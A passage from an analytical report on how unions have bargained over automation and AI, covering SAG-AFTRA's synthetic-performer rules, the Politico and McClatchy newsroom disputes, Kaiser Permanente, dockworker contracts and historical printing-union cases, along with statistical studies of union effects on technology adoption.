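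The studios' reason for waiting to set a price is understandable, because a price set too early may be badly wrong. But waiting also suits them, because the union may have less to bargain with once synthetic actors work well, just as Big Six had less by 1974.

As a compromise, the studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" over both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica is the strongest part of the rule, because the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, sees very little difference between what replicas and synthetics can do. A producer who only needs something too dangerous for an actor will therefore usually have to use a replica, which requires a real person to consent and be paid.

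If the two sides disagree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both have agreed to accept. It can seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. That is important. Let W be the pay a producer saves by breaking the rule, p the chance that it loses the case, and D the damages. The average gain from breaking the rule is

W − pD

If damages were capped at W, a producer would gain on average by taking the risk whenever p was below 1. Without the cap, the producer loses on average once D exceeds W/p. If the chance of losing is 50%, this happens when damages are more than twice the actor's pay.

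But the contract does not define "significant additional value", so nobody can estimate p with much confidence. Crabtree-Ireland thinks this helps the union, because companies dislike uncertainty too. He expects the process to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, thinks case-by-case talks will also show the two sides how to write firmer rules next time. But the vagueness could instead hurt the union, because an early ruling that accepted an ordinary cost saving as "value" would make the clause almost useless, and the union could not renegotiate it until 2030.

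The ban on using replicas during a strike protects the actors' leverage. Without it, a studio with scans of its actors might keep producing through a strike, as Chicago's newspapers did with typists in 1947. Synthetic performers come under the separate test of additional value, and it's not obvious how an arbitrator would judge one that a studio brought in because its actors had walked out.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that SAG-AFTRA members approved the deal by 91.42 percent on a turnout of 19.25 percent. In 2023 the vote was 78.33 percent on a turnout of 38.15 percent, by the union's count. Votes against therefore fell from about 8 percent of eligible members to under 2 percent. Welk's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* describes a group of actors who still wanted nothing less than a ban. According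 to Media City Groove, some members thought four years was too long to be locked in while AI moved so fast. RedShark News' *No more strikes* complains that the union has given up the right to strike over AI until 2030.

This last criticism seems the most serious in light of the printing cases, where consent quickly lost its value once the machines worked. The union kept the right to bargain over each synthetic performer, but it must rely on arbitrators for four years, during which the technology could improve a great deal.

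Joint bargaining helps both sides here, as it did in Germany, because no studio in the AMPTP loses work to another member that uses AI more freely. But if producers outside the agreement can make popular films with synthetic actors at much lower cost, the studios will have good grounds to complain that the rules make them uncompetitive.

### Politico's sixty days

Newsroom unions bargain with one company at a time, and their AI clauses vary. The best test of these clauses so far came at Politico, a political news company. About 260 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News belong to the PEN Guild, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*.

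POLITICO journalists ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect union members' jobs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*. Talking Biz News reports that AI-generated content must also meet the same ethical and editorial standards as human reporting. The notice rule can only delay a tool, while the standards rule can make one more expensive because somebody has to check its output.

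The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 over two products that Politico had launched without notice. One published live AI summaries of events such as the Democratic convention. The other, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, generated 500-word reports that cited journalists' work. On November 26, 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products.

According to the union's account of the findings, quoted by Press Gazette, the summaries ran in prominent places on the homepage without human editing, and Politico left factual errors uncorrected. The union's account also says the reports had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors and misinterpretations". The union won, so its account may be biased, but the conclusion that Politico gave no notice is simple enough that bias matters little.

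A remedy followed the ruling. In a statement published by the NewsGuild, Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the union at Politico, took the remedy to mean that "these tools do not belong in our newsroom". If she is right, the union got more than its contract guaranteed, since the 60-day notice rule would have let Politico introduce the tools after bargaining.

The ruling came 15 months after the first grievances, although the rule was meant to secure two months of talks before the tool was used. Politico used its summaries for the vice-presidential debate that October, after the union had complained. A printers' chapel in the 1960s could stop work immediately over an unapproved machine, but the journalists, who had a clear contract and won their case, could not stop the tool while they waited for the ruling. Their victory is more likely to affect the next employer, who now knows that an arbitrator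 may enforce such a clause.

The rule on standards may slow AI more than the notice period does, because an AI summary published without review costs almost nothing, while an edited one takes an editor's time. This human step is useful, unlike the resetting of news-agency tape, because the tools had made mistakes that an editor could have caught. As the tools improve, checking should become quicker, and the rule will cost publishers less.

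### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy, a newspaper chain in 30 markets, began using its "content scaling agent" early in 2026. The tool uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rework reporters' articles. Editors can use it to produce summaries, versions for particular audiences and roundups of several stories, all under new headlines, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*.

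Like mats and agency tape, the tool lets a publisher reuse existing work. McClatchy's reporters had no equivalent of the bogus rule, and their first dispute was over the use of their names.

At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, an early test site, the AI versions first carried a generic byline. The NewsGuild reports that McClatchy began putting real reporters' names on them in February. Pearl, a writer at Gizmodo, summarized the reported practice as adding human bylines unless a contract prevented it. Hoodline's *Sacramento Bee Reporters Stage Byline Revolt Over McClatchy AI Tool* (2026) reports that more than two dozen journalists at the Sacramento Bee withheld their names from stories that went through the tool.

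A right to withhold a byline doesn't ban or delay the tool. It hurts the publisher only if readers or search engines value a story less without a reporter's name. It still gives journalists control over something they care about, since reporters get the blame for errors published under their names. TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory* reported in April that unions at the Bee, the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star had also filed grievances.

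Management argues mainly that the company needs AI to survive. *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, published by What's New in Publishing, describes a recording in which executives told staff that AI was central to the company's future. Revenue had dropped by $34 million, audience growth had weakened and newsrooms were under pressure to produce more. Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, told a staff meeting that journalists who "embrace and experiment with this tool are going to win".

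The same newsletter reports that traffic to the AI versions looks promising but the subscriber figures are less encouraging. If that holds up, the tool is bringing in casual readers but doing little for the subscriptions that pay for reporting. It is too early to say whether any reporters have lost their jobs because of it.

The unions in Washington State and Idaho held a one-day strike in May 2026 after negotiating jointly with McClatchy for a year. The Washington union represents 31 workers at four papers, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026). They wanted higher pay, "ethical limits" on AI and time to pursue serious stories without being punished for not producing clickbait. The Stranger reported that the union had proposed labels on AI content, human review, a ban on impersonating journalists and a guarantee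 that AI would not replace reporters. Kristine Sherred, a reporter who co-chairs the Tacoma unit, told The Stranger that she understood why struggling newspapers wanted to use AI to keep up.

Of these proposals, only the guarantee against replacement would directly limit how many jobs McClatchy could cut by using AI. The labels, review and ban on impersonation set conditions on how the tool is used, and a publisher could accept all of them and still use it everywhere.

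The strikers also accused McClatchy of bargaining in bad faith and refusing to send, or even name, its decision-makers. CWA District 2-13's *Newspaper Guild Members Hold One-Day ULP Strike* reports these accusations and cites an AI-generated story that wrongly reported that a local brewery had closed. A member of the Idaho union told the Columbia Journalism Review that McClatchy did accept a few provisions on generative AI there. A one-day strike by so few people probably cost the chain very little, and it left the tool in use.

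Canadian employers have resisted AI clauses by arguing that the technology is moving too fast and that nobody yet knows its effects (Wexler, 2026, *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*). This is a fair objection to detailed rules about particular tools, which may soon be out of date, but a weaker one to a notice period or a guarantee against layoffs, because neither requires anyone to predict what the tools will do.

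Some journalists want much more. The union at the New York Times has sought the right to approve generative AI tools before the newsroom uses them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That would be close to the veto that Big Six gave up in 1974.

At McClatchy, the tool has at least helped the unions recruit. In late April, a handful of journalists at the Centre Daily Times began discussing a union, and the company agreed to have an independent party check the signed union cards against its staff list. Six McClatchy newsrooms have unionized in six years, and the company voluntarily recognized each union. Newsrooms are unionizing one at a time, while McClatchy can introduce its tool across the whole chain.

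## Hospitals, ports, hotels and public services: other agreements on automation and AI

McClatchy's unions bargain for one newsroom or a few at a time, while unions in hospitals, ports and hotels often cover tens of thousands of people. The rights these larger unions have won over new technology vary widely. Some must be told about a tool before the employer uses it. Others must be consulted, though managers still make the decision. A few can veto a tool, and many get compensation, such as money, retraining or a promise of another job.

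### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit, insures 12.9 million people and treats them in its own hospitals and clinics. In August 2025 it agreed on rules for AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its more than 240,000 employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) sat in on the talks and give the fullest account in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. They are sympathetic observers. Kochan had earlier presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in decisions on AI, and both sides could comment on a draft of the report.

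At Kaiser, seventeen negotiators from each side spent more than 150 hours on AI, and disagreed most about when workers should hear of a new tool. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when managers decide which problem to solve. Managers answered that Kaiser's regions buy technology separately and that many decisions are confidential. They thought that in some cases workers could realistically join only when planning for the rollout began. One manager warned that nobody could define "inception" well enough to put it in a contract, and that trying would lead to many grievances.

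That objection is reasonable, but Politico's contract avoids it by counting 60 days back from the date a tool comes into use. Kaiser Permanente's agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, *AI and Technology* (2025), commits Kaiser to "timely communication" about technology that affects people's work, but doesn't give a number of days. Its only specific duty to inform the unions covers AI that monitors productivity or performance, and there Kaiser follows "local practice". The unions had also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, which managers said might not be feasible.

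The agreement set up a national task force of five union and five management members. It discusses projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets and can recommend how to develop them, introduce them and train people to use them, but it cannot stop or postpone them. Kaiser also has more than 3,500 unit-based teams below the task force, in which workers and managers from one department meet regularly to improve how they work. These teams will be trained to suggest uses for AI. Neither the task force nor the teams replace Kaiser's duty to notify local unions and bargain with them over the effects of a change, so any power to delay a tool still comes from the local contracts.

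The unions also wanted to protect a worker's right to override an AI recommendation. Managers replied that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions. But the unions also represent many workers without licenses. The two sides settled on the phrase "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". This may help a nurse who disagrees with a tool about one patient, but it doesn't give workers a say in whether Kaiser buys the tool.

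If anything, the agreement may speed up the adoption of AI. Its expected outcomes include "successful, accelerated" implementation, and the union side argued throughout that workers who were involved early would spot faults before they became expensive. Managers also seemed to accept that union representatives could calm their colleagues' fears. The ITU's locals did something similar in the 1890s, when they helped hand compositors learn the Linotype.

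#### What happens to a displaced worker

The negotiators said little about layoffs because an older contract already covered them. Under the Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999), Kaiser agrees to move displaced employees to other work instead of laying them off. The new job should match the old one, as far as possible, in hours, classification, location, pay and shift. Employees who have to take a lower-paid job keep their old rate for a year, then move to the new one. The Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections* reported that Kaiser had to keep employees on the payroll for a year if it found no other job for them.

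Suppose an AI tool removes 100 jobs that pay $80,000 a year. If Kaiser moves all 100 people into vacancies that pay $60,000, it spends an extra $2 million in the first year and saves $8 million every year. If it can place nobody and keeps them all for a year, it saves nothing in the first year. Neither cost would deter a manager for long. In the earlier example of the New York Times's guarantee, the newspaper paid for nearly six years of work for each printer it did not need. Kaiser's promise is shorter, but it also covers people hired after 1999.

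The guarantee has an important exception. In "extraordinary circumstances" the two sides meet to review what is appropriate, and Kaiser's leaders decide which circumstances qualify. The examples include technological changes that affect job classifications. AI might bring such changes for medical coders or call-center staff, so the guarantee is weakest in the case that worries workers most.

#### After the strikes

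The AI agreement survived a dispute over pay. The Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, struck again for four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser stopped bargaining nationally. The unions then accepted Kaiser's October offer of a 21.5 percent raise over four years, and the AI terms went into each local contract as an addendum. Kaiser announced on April 16 that members had ratified 52 contracts (*Alliance unions ratify new contracts*, 2026). The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August.

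The task force may be less secure than the job protection. *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), Kaiser Permanente's March offer to unions in Oregon and Hawaii, would keep the 1999 agreement in force but move unit-based teams and joint task forces into a separate document with an initial term ending on December 31, 2026. American labor law treats these teams and task forces as "permissive" subjects, which an employer may refuse to bargain over. During the initial term, the two sides would discuss how to rebuild their partnership. If those discussions failed, the document would not lapse automatically but would last as long as the underlying partnership agreement.

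There is little evidence yet of how well the agreement works. In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) reported that Kaiser was upgrading its database of team projects so that people across the organization could see AI pilots, which should help good ideas spread. A better test will be whether the task force ever changes what Kaiser buys. Kochan and colleagues noticed that few of the managers at the talks made decisions about technology, and they urge Kaiser to add the executives who do to the task force.

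### The East and Gulf Coast ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, bargained directly over the pace of automation. It had vowed to accept no automation or semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. Its members struck for three days in October 2024. The strike ended with a deal on wages, but the union and port employers did not agree on automation until January 8, 2025, according to gCaptain's *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos as Dockworkers Seal Landmark Labor*. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* puts the number of container workers covered at 24,000.

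The signed *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for the shipping lines and terminal operators, bans fully automated terminals and cargo equipment until September 30, 2030. It defines these as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* adds that the contract keeps automation, AI and quantum computing out of clerical work.

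Other new technology has to go through a procedure, unless it is minor and both sides agree to skip it:

1. The employer announces its plan and negotiates with the affected local unions for up to 120 days. It can demonstrate the equipment for about 30 days during the talks.
2. If they fail to agree, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve what is left.
3. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

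The full procedure therefore takes about seven months plus the hearing. The union cannot refuse at the end, because the arbitrator's decision binds both sides, so for most technology the contract gives the union a delay and a chance to negotiate staffing. The employer may not buy the equipment until the procedure is over, which makes the delay harder to avoid. An employer who only has to give notice can order a machine the same day and let the notice period run while the manufacturer builds it.

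The penalties are also stronger than those in the newsroom contracts. If an audit finds that a terminal has broken the rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the ILA may withhold labor. At that rate, the penalty for the 15 months that Politico's journalists waited for a ruling would have been about $4.6 million.

#### One operator for each crane

The contract allows remote operation of the cranes that stack containers in the yard, where automation is now growing. The employer must provide at least one operator per new crane whenever ships and trucks are being served at the same time. The two sides negotiate staffing locally when only a ship is being worked. The operator must also control the movement of the container, so merely watching a screen would not satisfy the rule.

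If one person could safely supervise four such cranes, a terminal with 36 of them would need nine operators at busy times, but the contract requires 36. This removes much of the saving on labor, though the terminal can still stack containers more densely. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has, and says other ports will probably follow. It also says the deal adds a job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use, but the signed contract keeps current staffing on existing cranes.

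The ILA has a longer record of taking payment for lost work. Since 1960, shipping lines have paid a royalty on containerized cargo that the union's members did not pack or unpack. Two royalties of $1 a ton now fund extra wages, and a third pays for health care. With other charges, the standard total was $5.10 a ton. Containers took over the trade anyway, so the charge was evidently too small to stop them. On some routes, however, the full charge hurt carriers that used ILA labor, so from 2015 the union and the employers cut it to 55 cents for cargo between the Caribbean region and ports in Florida and along the Gulf.

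On the West Coast, a different union accepted automation. The contract there, as quoted by the employers' association (PMA, 2019), forbids the union to interfere with "labor-saving devices" and recognizes that "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" will displace traditional work. An operator in Los Angeles may therefore build a fully automated terminal, which the East Coast contract forbids in New Jersey. This makes the East Coast ban the clearest contractual limit on the pace of automation since Big Six's veto of 1965. Its effect by 2030 may still be modest, since terminals take years to plan and build, and some operators might not have automated fully by then anyway.

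Rotterdam's dockworkers won job protection instead. Two highly automated container terminals had opened there in 2015, and the following January the port's container workers struck for 24 hours. Later in 2016 employers promised them no compulsory layoffs until 2020. The new terminals were already running, so the deal could affect only the terms on which the older terminals shrank. The job guarantee lasted about four years, far less than the New York printers' guarantee.

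### Notice and retraining in Las Vegas

UNITE HERE, the main North American union of hotel workers, won technology clauses in 2018, when contracts for nearly 100,000 of its members were about to expire. Technology was the last issue that its Las Vegas local, the Culinary Union, settled as it prepared to strike. According to *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026), which is based on the union's own report, management must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does and negotiate before using it. Displaced workers get severance pay and a right to be recalled. The employer pays for training, and jobs that the technology creates stay in the union.

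The clauses cover tools that change a job as well as those that replace it, because the union had found that most hotel technology changed jobs rather than replacing them. Housekeepers used to work through a paper list of rooms in whatever order suited them. An app then began sending them one room at a time and putting important guests' rooms first, so they pushed heavy carts back and forth along the same corridors. They later used data they had collected themselves to win back the right to plan their route.

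A hotel with a duty to negotiate doesn't have to reach an agreement, so it can presumably go ahead if the talks fail. The notice costs it little if it plans early. If a machine would save $1 million a year, a six-month delay means a one-time loss of about $500,000 in savings, and less if the hotel uses those months for installation.

Compensation had a larger effect in at least one case. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers recorded the bartending work they still had to do, went to arbitration and won the largest awards in the union's history. Harrison reports that the machines became unprofitable for the casinos. Similarly, at the New York Post in 1965, Big Six's demand for half the savings from a computer made it not worth having.

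The clauses spread after a strike of more than 100 days at Marriott hotels, where technology was again the last issue settled. They covered about a quarter of UNITE HERE's members by the end of 2019 and cover about two-thirds now.

### An Ontario hospital ruling and a bookshop clause

Ontario's hospital workers may not strike, so when they and their employers cannot agree, an arbitration board writes the contract. In 2026 the Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The board refused on August 17 in an award covering 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board thought the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

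The union lost its clause, but the reasoning will make it harder for a hospital to argue that the older article does not apply to AI. That article may still require less than the union wanted, because a duty that starts when a hospital expects to use AI would begin earlier than one that starts when a change is about to affect jobs.

Workers at Solid State Books, a bookshop in Washington, D.C., have a contract that prohibits displacing them with AI. Their employer probably gave up little by agreeing to this, since a bookshop has few jobs that current AI could do. McClatchy's journalists asked for a similar guarantee, but their employer would give up far more by granting it.

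### How common these rights are

The agreements differ in how much they can do to the pace of adoption.

| Right | Example | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Las Vegas hotels: up to six months | A short delay, which an employer can often plan around |
| Consultation | Kaiser's national task force | No direct effect; may speed adoption |
| Negotiation, then arbitration | New port technology | About seven months or more, before the employer can buy |
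| Veto or ban | Fully automated port equipment | Stops it until the contract ends |
| Compensation | Casino drink dispensers; Kaiser's job transfers | Slows adoption only if the cost approaches the saving |

The most effective rights seem to be the rarest, though nobody has good figures. Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center has inventoried technology provisions in more than 500 American union contracts. She explains in Technically's *automation meets arbitration* that recent clauses often concern process, meaning notice, information and a formal role in discussions. Others cover retraining, job protection and limits on surveillance. Her inventory collects examples, so it cannot show what share of workers has each kind of right.

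*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) gives a rough measure of how common clauses on electronic monitoring and automated management are, based on a survey of 1,634 American union members in early 2025. About 38 percent reported at least one such clause. Notice was the most common, at 23 percent, followed by an explanation of how the employer would use the data, at 18 percent. Only 12 percent reported a right to correct the data. The survey did not cover vetoes, job guarantees or payment.

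Another 42 percent did not know what their contract contained, so the true share with such a clause could be anywhere from 38 to 80 percent, even if all the other answers were correct. Some may have been wrong. Of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported a clause, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025, which is surprising because unions now pay much more attention to the subject. Members whose unions had prepared to strike during the last negotiations were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause.

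## When unions changed the pace of automation, and when only the terms

It is too early to know how most of the recent clauses on AI will turn out. The printing disputes are over, so it is easier to see how each union's method affected the pace of automation and what it did for the union's members.

A union's delay is the gap between the year an employer adopted a machine and the year it would have adopted it without the union. Nobody can observe the second year, so the estimates below rely on what other newspapers did or, for London, on the year the company had its equipment ready. They are rough, and the long ones are more likely to be too high than too low.

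| Technology | Union's method | Likely delay | Existing workers | Later workers | Union afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype, United States, 1889-1904 | Claimed the keyboard, trained members | None; perhaps faster | Most kept their trade, with a shorter day | Good jobs, but limited access for apprentices | Strong until the 1960s |
| Advertising mats, United States | Reset the advertisements (bogus) | Little | Paid make-work | The same while the rule lasted | Little effect |
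| News-agency tape, New York, 1951-63 | Right to reset, then a strike | Up to 12 years | A share of the savings | Fewer jobs | Still strong |
| Typesetting computers, New York, 1965-74 | Veto | Perhaps 5 to 10 years | Kept their jobs | Fewer jobs | Lost much of its leverage by 1974 |
| Cold type, New York, to 1978 | Veto, then job guarantees | 0 to 5 years | Jobs for life | Almost no jobs | ITU merged into another union in 1986 |
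| Direct input, London, 1979-86 | Refusal, backed by stoppages | About 7 years at The Times | Kept their jobs until 1986, then redundancy pay | Very few jobs | Lost recognition |
| Computer typesetting, West Germany, 1978 | National agreement | Probably little | Eight-year claim on some tasks, protected pay | Some trained on the new systems | Kept national bargaining |

The long delays all happened in New York and London, where the unions could shut down a whole newspaper. In both cities, the delay ended within months of a publisher showing it could print without its compositors.

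The last column probably reflects the technology more than the union's choices. Big Six's veto was unusual, so the national union would probably have shrunk about as much without it.

### How long were the delays?

The news agencies were selling tape by 1951, but most New York dailies could not use it for their financial tables until the settlement of 1963. Even then, Parker reports, they could use it to set only two-thirds of the material they had hoped to. In 1965 they agreed to pay all their direct savings from outside tape into the union's automation fund. After that a publisher gained little from tape except speed, so the union may have discouraged its use even after the 12-year delay ended.

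The delay in adopting computers is harder to estimate. In 1962 the Los Angeles Times began driving its Linotypes with tape from a computer, according to History of Information's *At the Los Angeles Times Computers Control Hyphenation & Justification of Text*. Oliver reported in *Computers Producing Newspapers In U.S.* that by January 1963 the system was producing 50 columns of type a day and had eliminated half of the paper's 100 typesetting jobs. New York's publishers won the right to install such machines in 1974, 12 years after the Los Angeles Times began using them.

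In 1962 the Los Angeles Times was still casting metal type, and its computer only spaced the lines. Counting from then to July 1978, when the New York Times gave up hot metal, gives a gap of 16 years but compares two different technologies. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The L.A. Times Part One* reports that hot metal had gone from the Los Angeles Times and nearly every other American newspaper by about 1977. The New York Times was therefore late to give it up, but it may have been only a few years behind Los Angeles, and it was two years ahead of the Washington Post.

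Los Angeles is also a poor guide to what New York would have done without a union. The family that owned the Los Angeles Times was among the most aggressively anti-union in Southern California, according to Editor & Publisher's *The LA Times Flirts with Unionization, Defying Its History*. They may have wanted the computer partly to make compositors easier to replace. The paper also moved unusually early. Three years after the failed first attempt at computer typesetting for newspapers, printing businesses worldwide had only about 200 computers in use or on order, according to National Academies Press' *Computerized Publishing*. An average paper without a union would have bought a computer later than the Times did.

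Comparing newspapers doesn't easily isolate the effect of unions, because larger papers also tended to have stronger unions. Time magazine called craft unions' resistance the biggest obstacle to newspaper automation, and said labor problems were holding back automation at the New York Times. It contrasted such papers with smaller ones, like the Augusta Chronicle in Georgia, that were trying the new systems and liking them. But small papers were probably easier to convert, whatever their unions wanted.

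The New York dispute may also have affected the newspapers used for comparison. Oliver expected the 1962-63 strike to hasten automation. If it frightened publishers elsewhere into buying computers sooner, that would explain part of the gap.

Allowing for all this, a reasonable guess is that Big Six delayed line-spacing computers by five to ten years. It may have delayed the complete change to cold type by up to about five years or, judging by the Washington Post, not at all.

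The London estimate is firmer because The Times already owned the system, and the NGA kept the paper's journalists from using it. Reporters at New York's Daily News were typing directly into a computer by 1981, under a union contract.

### Does the type of union explain it?

Parker argues that craft unions resist machines because nearly all their members stand to lose, while industry-wide unions also represent people who would gain.

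To test this, Parker compared Big Six with the industrial unions of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, using the federation's archives and newspaper reports. Over nine days of congressional hearings in October 1955, no witness, including those from the unions, opposed automation. The industrial unions asked for retraining, early retirement and job cuts through attrition.

The theory also fits some recent cases. The dockworkers' union, whose members do closely related work, banned fully automated terminals, while the hotel union, which covers many occupations, settled for notice and training. But Parker's evidence on the industrial unions is mostly what national leaders said and proposed, and locals may have behaved differently inside the plants. Two cases are also too few to show how large the effect is.

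The theory explains less well why similar unions made different choices. The ITU represented compositors both times, but it welcomed the Linotype in 1889 and fought agency tape in 1962. Two glassworkers' unions took opposite positions on the same bottle machine. Parker accepts that a craft union may accept a machine if most of its members expect to keep working, which probably explains why the ITU welcomed the Linotype. If so, the usefulness of the old skill mattered more in that case than the structure of the union.

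### What the statistical studies found

Studies of many firms disagree about whether unions slow new technology. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) compared more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use advanced technologies. An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), covered 28 countries and found the same pattern for robots and for AI tools that analyze data. Both versions compared workplaces at one point in time, so they cannot rule out that well-run firms tend to have both representatives and robots.

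Using workplace surveys from Britain and Norway, Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2021) found in *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* that local bargaining was associated with more product innovation. They argue that unions prefer new products to labor-saving processes. A study that counts all innovation together could therefore overstate unions' support for automation.

*Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, found the opposite for AI in the United States. It compared changes in public companies' AI investment after workers unionized. Companies that unionized invested more cautiously, especially where employees felt insecure and the work was more exposed to AI. They also gained more value from the AI investments they did make. Park and colleagues think unions make firms choose and introduce AI more carefully, but the average gain could also rise simply because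 firms dropped their least promising projects. The study measures AI investment through firms' staff, so it probably misses much of what companies spend on ready-made tools.

The conflict probably arises mainly because worker representation differs between Europe and America. An American union usually bargains over pay with a single employer. Once that employer has paid for a machine, the union can demand part of the gain, as Big Six did when it asked the New York Post for half the wage savings from its computer. Employers who expect this will invest less. In much of Europe, industry agreements largely set pay rates, and workplace representatives deal more with training and how work is organized. A firm that buys a robot there has less reason to fear that its workers will demand a share of the resulting profits.

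Norway offers better evidence of cause and effect, because the government quadrupled the maximum tax deduction for union dues between 2002 and 2010. This made joining cheaper, especially at firms where dues had been high, so membership rose for reasons that had little to do with technology.

*How Do Firms Respond to Unions?* (Dodini, Stansbury and Willén, 2023) used this change to study manufacturers. When the share of a firm's workers in unions rose by one percentage point, pay per worker rose by about 1 percent, employment by 1 percent and spending on capital by 0.9 percent. Capital per worker therefore hardly changed, which suggests that firms did not respond to higher pay by replacing people with machines. In the private sector as a whole, though, the average firm cut jobs. Dodini and colleagues attribute the difference to market power, because many manufacturers could raise their prices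 and had previously been able to hold down both pay and hiring.

Kostøl and Svarstad (2023), in *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, also used changes in the tax rules, with data on all Norwegian workplaces from 2000 to 2014. They found that unions raised the relative pay of workers in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, and that employers then wanted relatively fewer of these workers. A summary by the Norwegian research institute Fafo, *Trade unions contribute to technological change in the workplace*, concludes that unions speed up technological change in this way. That is an inference, because the study measured which jobs firms kept and did not count machines.

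These two results are compatible, since a manufacturer can employ more people overall while moving away from routine jobs. Kostøl and Svarstad also found that unions affected the number of routine workers even at a given level of relative pay. Similarly, the small-town printers' contracts seem to have influenced staffing as well as wages.

American evidence on jobs suggests that unions mainly change which workers automation harms. *Technological Change and Unions* (Huetsch, 2024) compared routine manual jobs across metropolitan areas since 1980. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of workers under 30 in these jobs fell by an extra 11 percent in highly unionized areas compared with weakly unionized ones, and their pay fell by an extra 9 percent relative to the average in those jobs. Total routine employment also fell faster at first where unions were strong, but the gap had mostly closed by 2020.

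Huetsch explains this by saying that layoffs are expensive in a unionized firm, so an employer that expects to automate stops hiring beforehand. The New York Times may have done this to some extent, since about a third of its printers' jobs had gone by 1974, before it replaced its Linotypes. On this account, a union can delay automation, but jobs can still disappear before the new machines arrive.

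Brookings' *Organized labor and the employment trajectories of workers in routine jobs* estimates that union membership made American workers 13 percentage points more likely to stay in a routine occupation over two decades, and 5 points less likely to become unemployed. Better pay gives union members a reason to stay, so this doesn't prove that automation came more slowly. Together with Huetsch's results, the estimates suggest that older workers stayed in these occupations while fewer young people entered them.

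One study directly challenges the idea that unions win the terms. In *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets*, Dertouzos and Quinn (1985) studied how American daily newspapers introduced the new typesetting technology. They found that where employment relationships were long-term, displaced workers were likely to get some compensation regardless of how the workers had organized. Institutions and markets affected only the form of that compensation. They conclude that workers have few incentives to resist new technology.

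That conclusion seems too strong. The form of compensation matters, since a few months' severance is worth far less than a job for life. At Wapping, the company dismissed its strikers without redundancy pay and paid them any only after months of picketing. Still, the study is a good reason not to credit unions with every payment to a displaced printer.

### Which conditions mattered most

The best-supported finding is that a union's power depended on whether the employer could operate without the strikers. The Daily News beat a stoppage in 1974 using machines that Big Six had spent years keeping out, and Murdoch won in 1986 using a plant that had not been ready in September 1985. In each case the workers were the same as before and little else had changed, so these cases are better tests than comparisons between cities.

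An employer also needed the other crafts to keep working, and they often did. In 1964 the Newspaper Guild helped break an ITU strike at three Toronto papers, according to Time, and the ITU then helped break a Guild strike at two papers in Albany.

The next factor is whether the old skill was still useful. The Linotype needed a printer's knowledge, but the old skills were not useful for the Owens bottle machine or direct input. This evidence covers several industries, but it mainly explains who got the new jobs. It explains less about timing, since the Linotype spread quickly and direct input came late to The Times.

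The evidence that industry-wide bargaining matters is good but less direct. West German publishers accepted costly terms partly because their competitors faced the same ones, and the European studies fit the idea that broad bargaining protects workers without discouraging investment. But Europe differs from America in many other ways, and no printing case shows the same union before and after it gained national coverage.

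Non-union competitors clearly hurt the stonecutters and one of the glass unions. The evidence of such harm is thinner for newspapers, because they sold mainly in their own cities. New York's publishers lost no readers to the Los Angeles Times, however cheaply it set type, which probably helps explain why a delay could last so long. They did lose readers to television and the suburbs, but they might have lost them even with computers.

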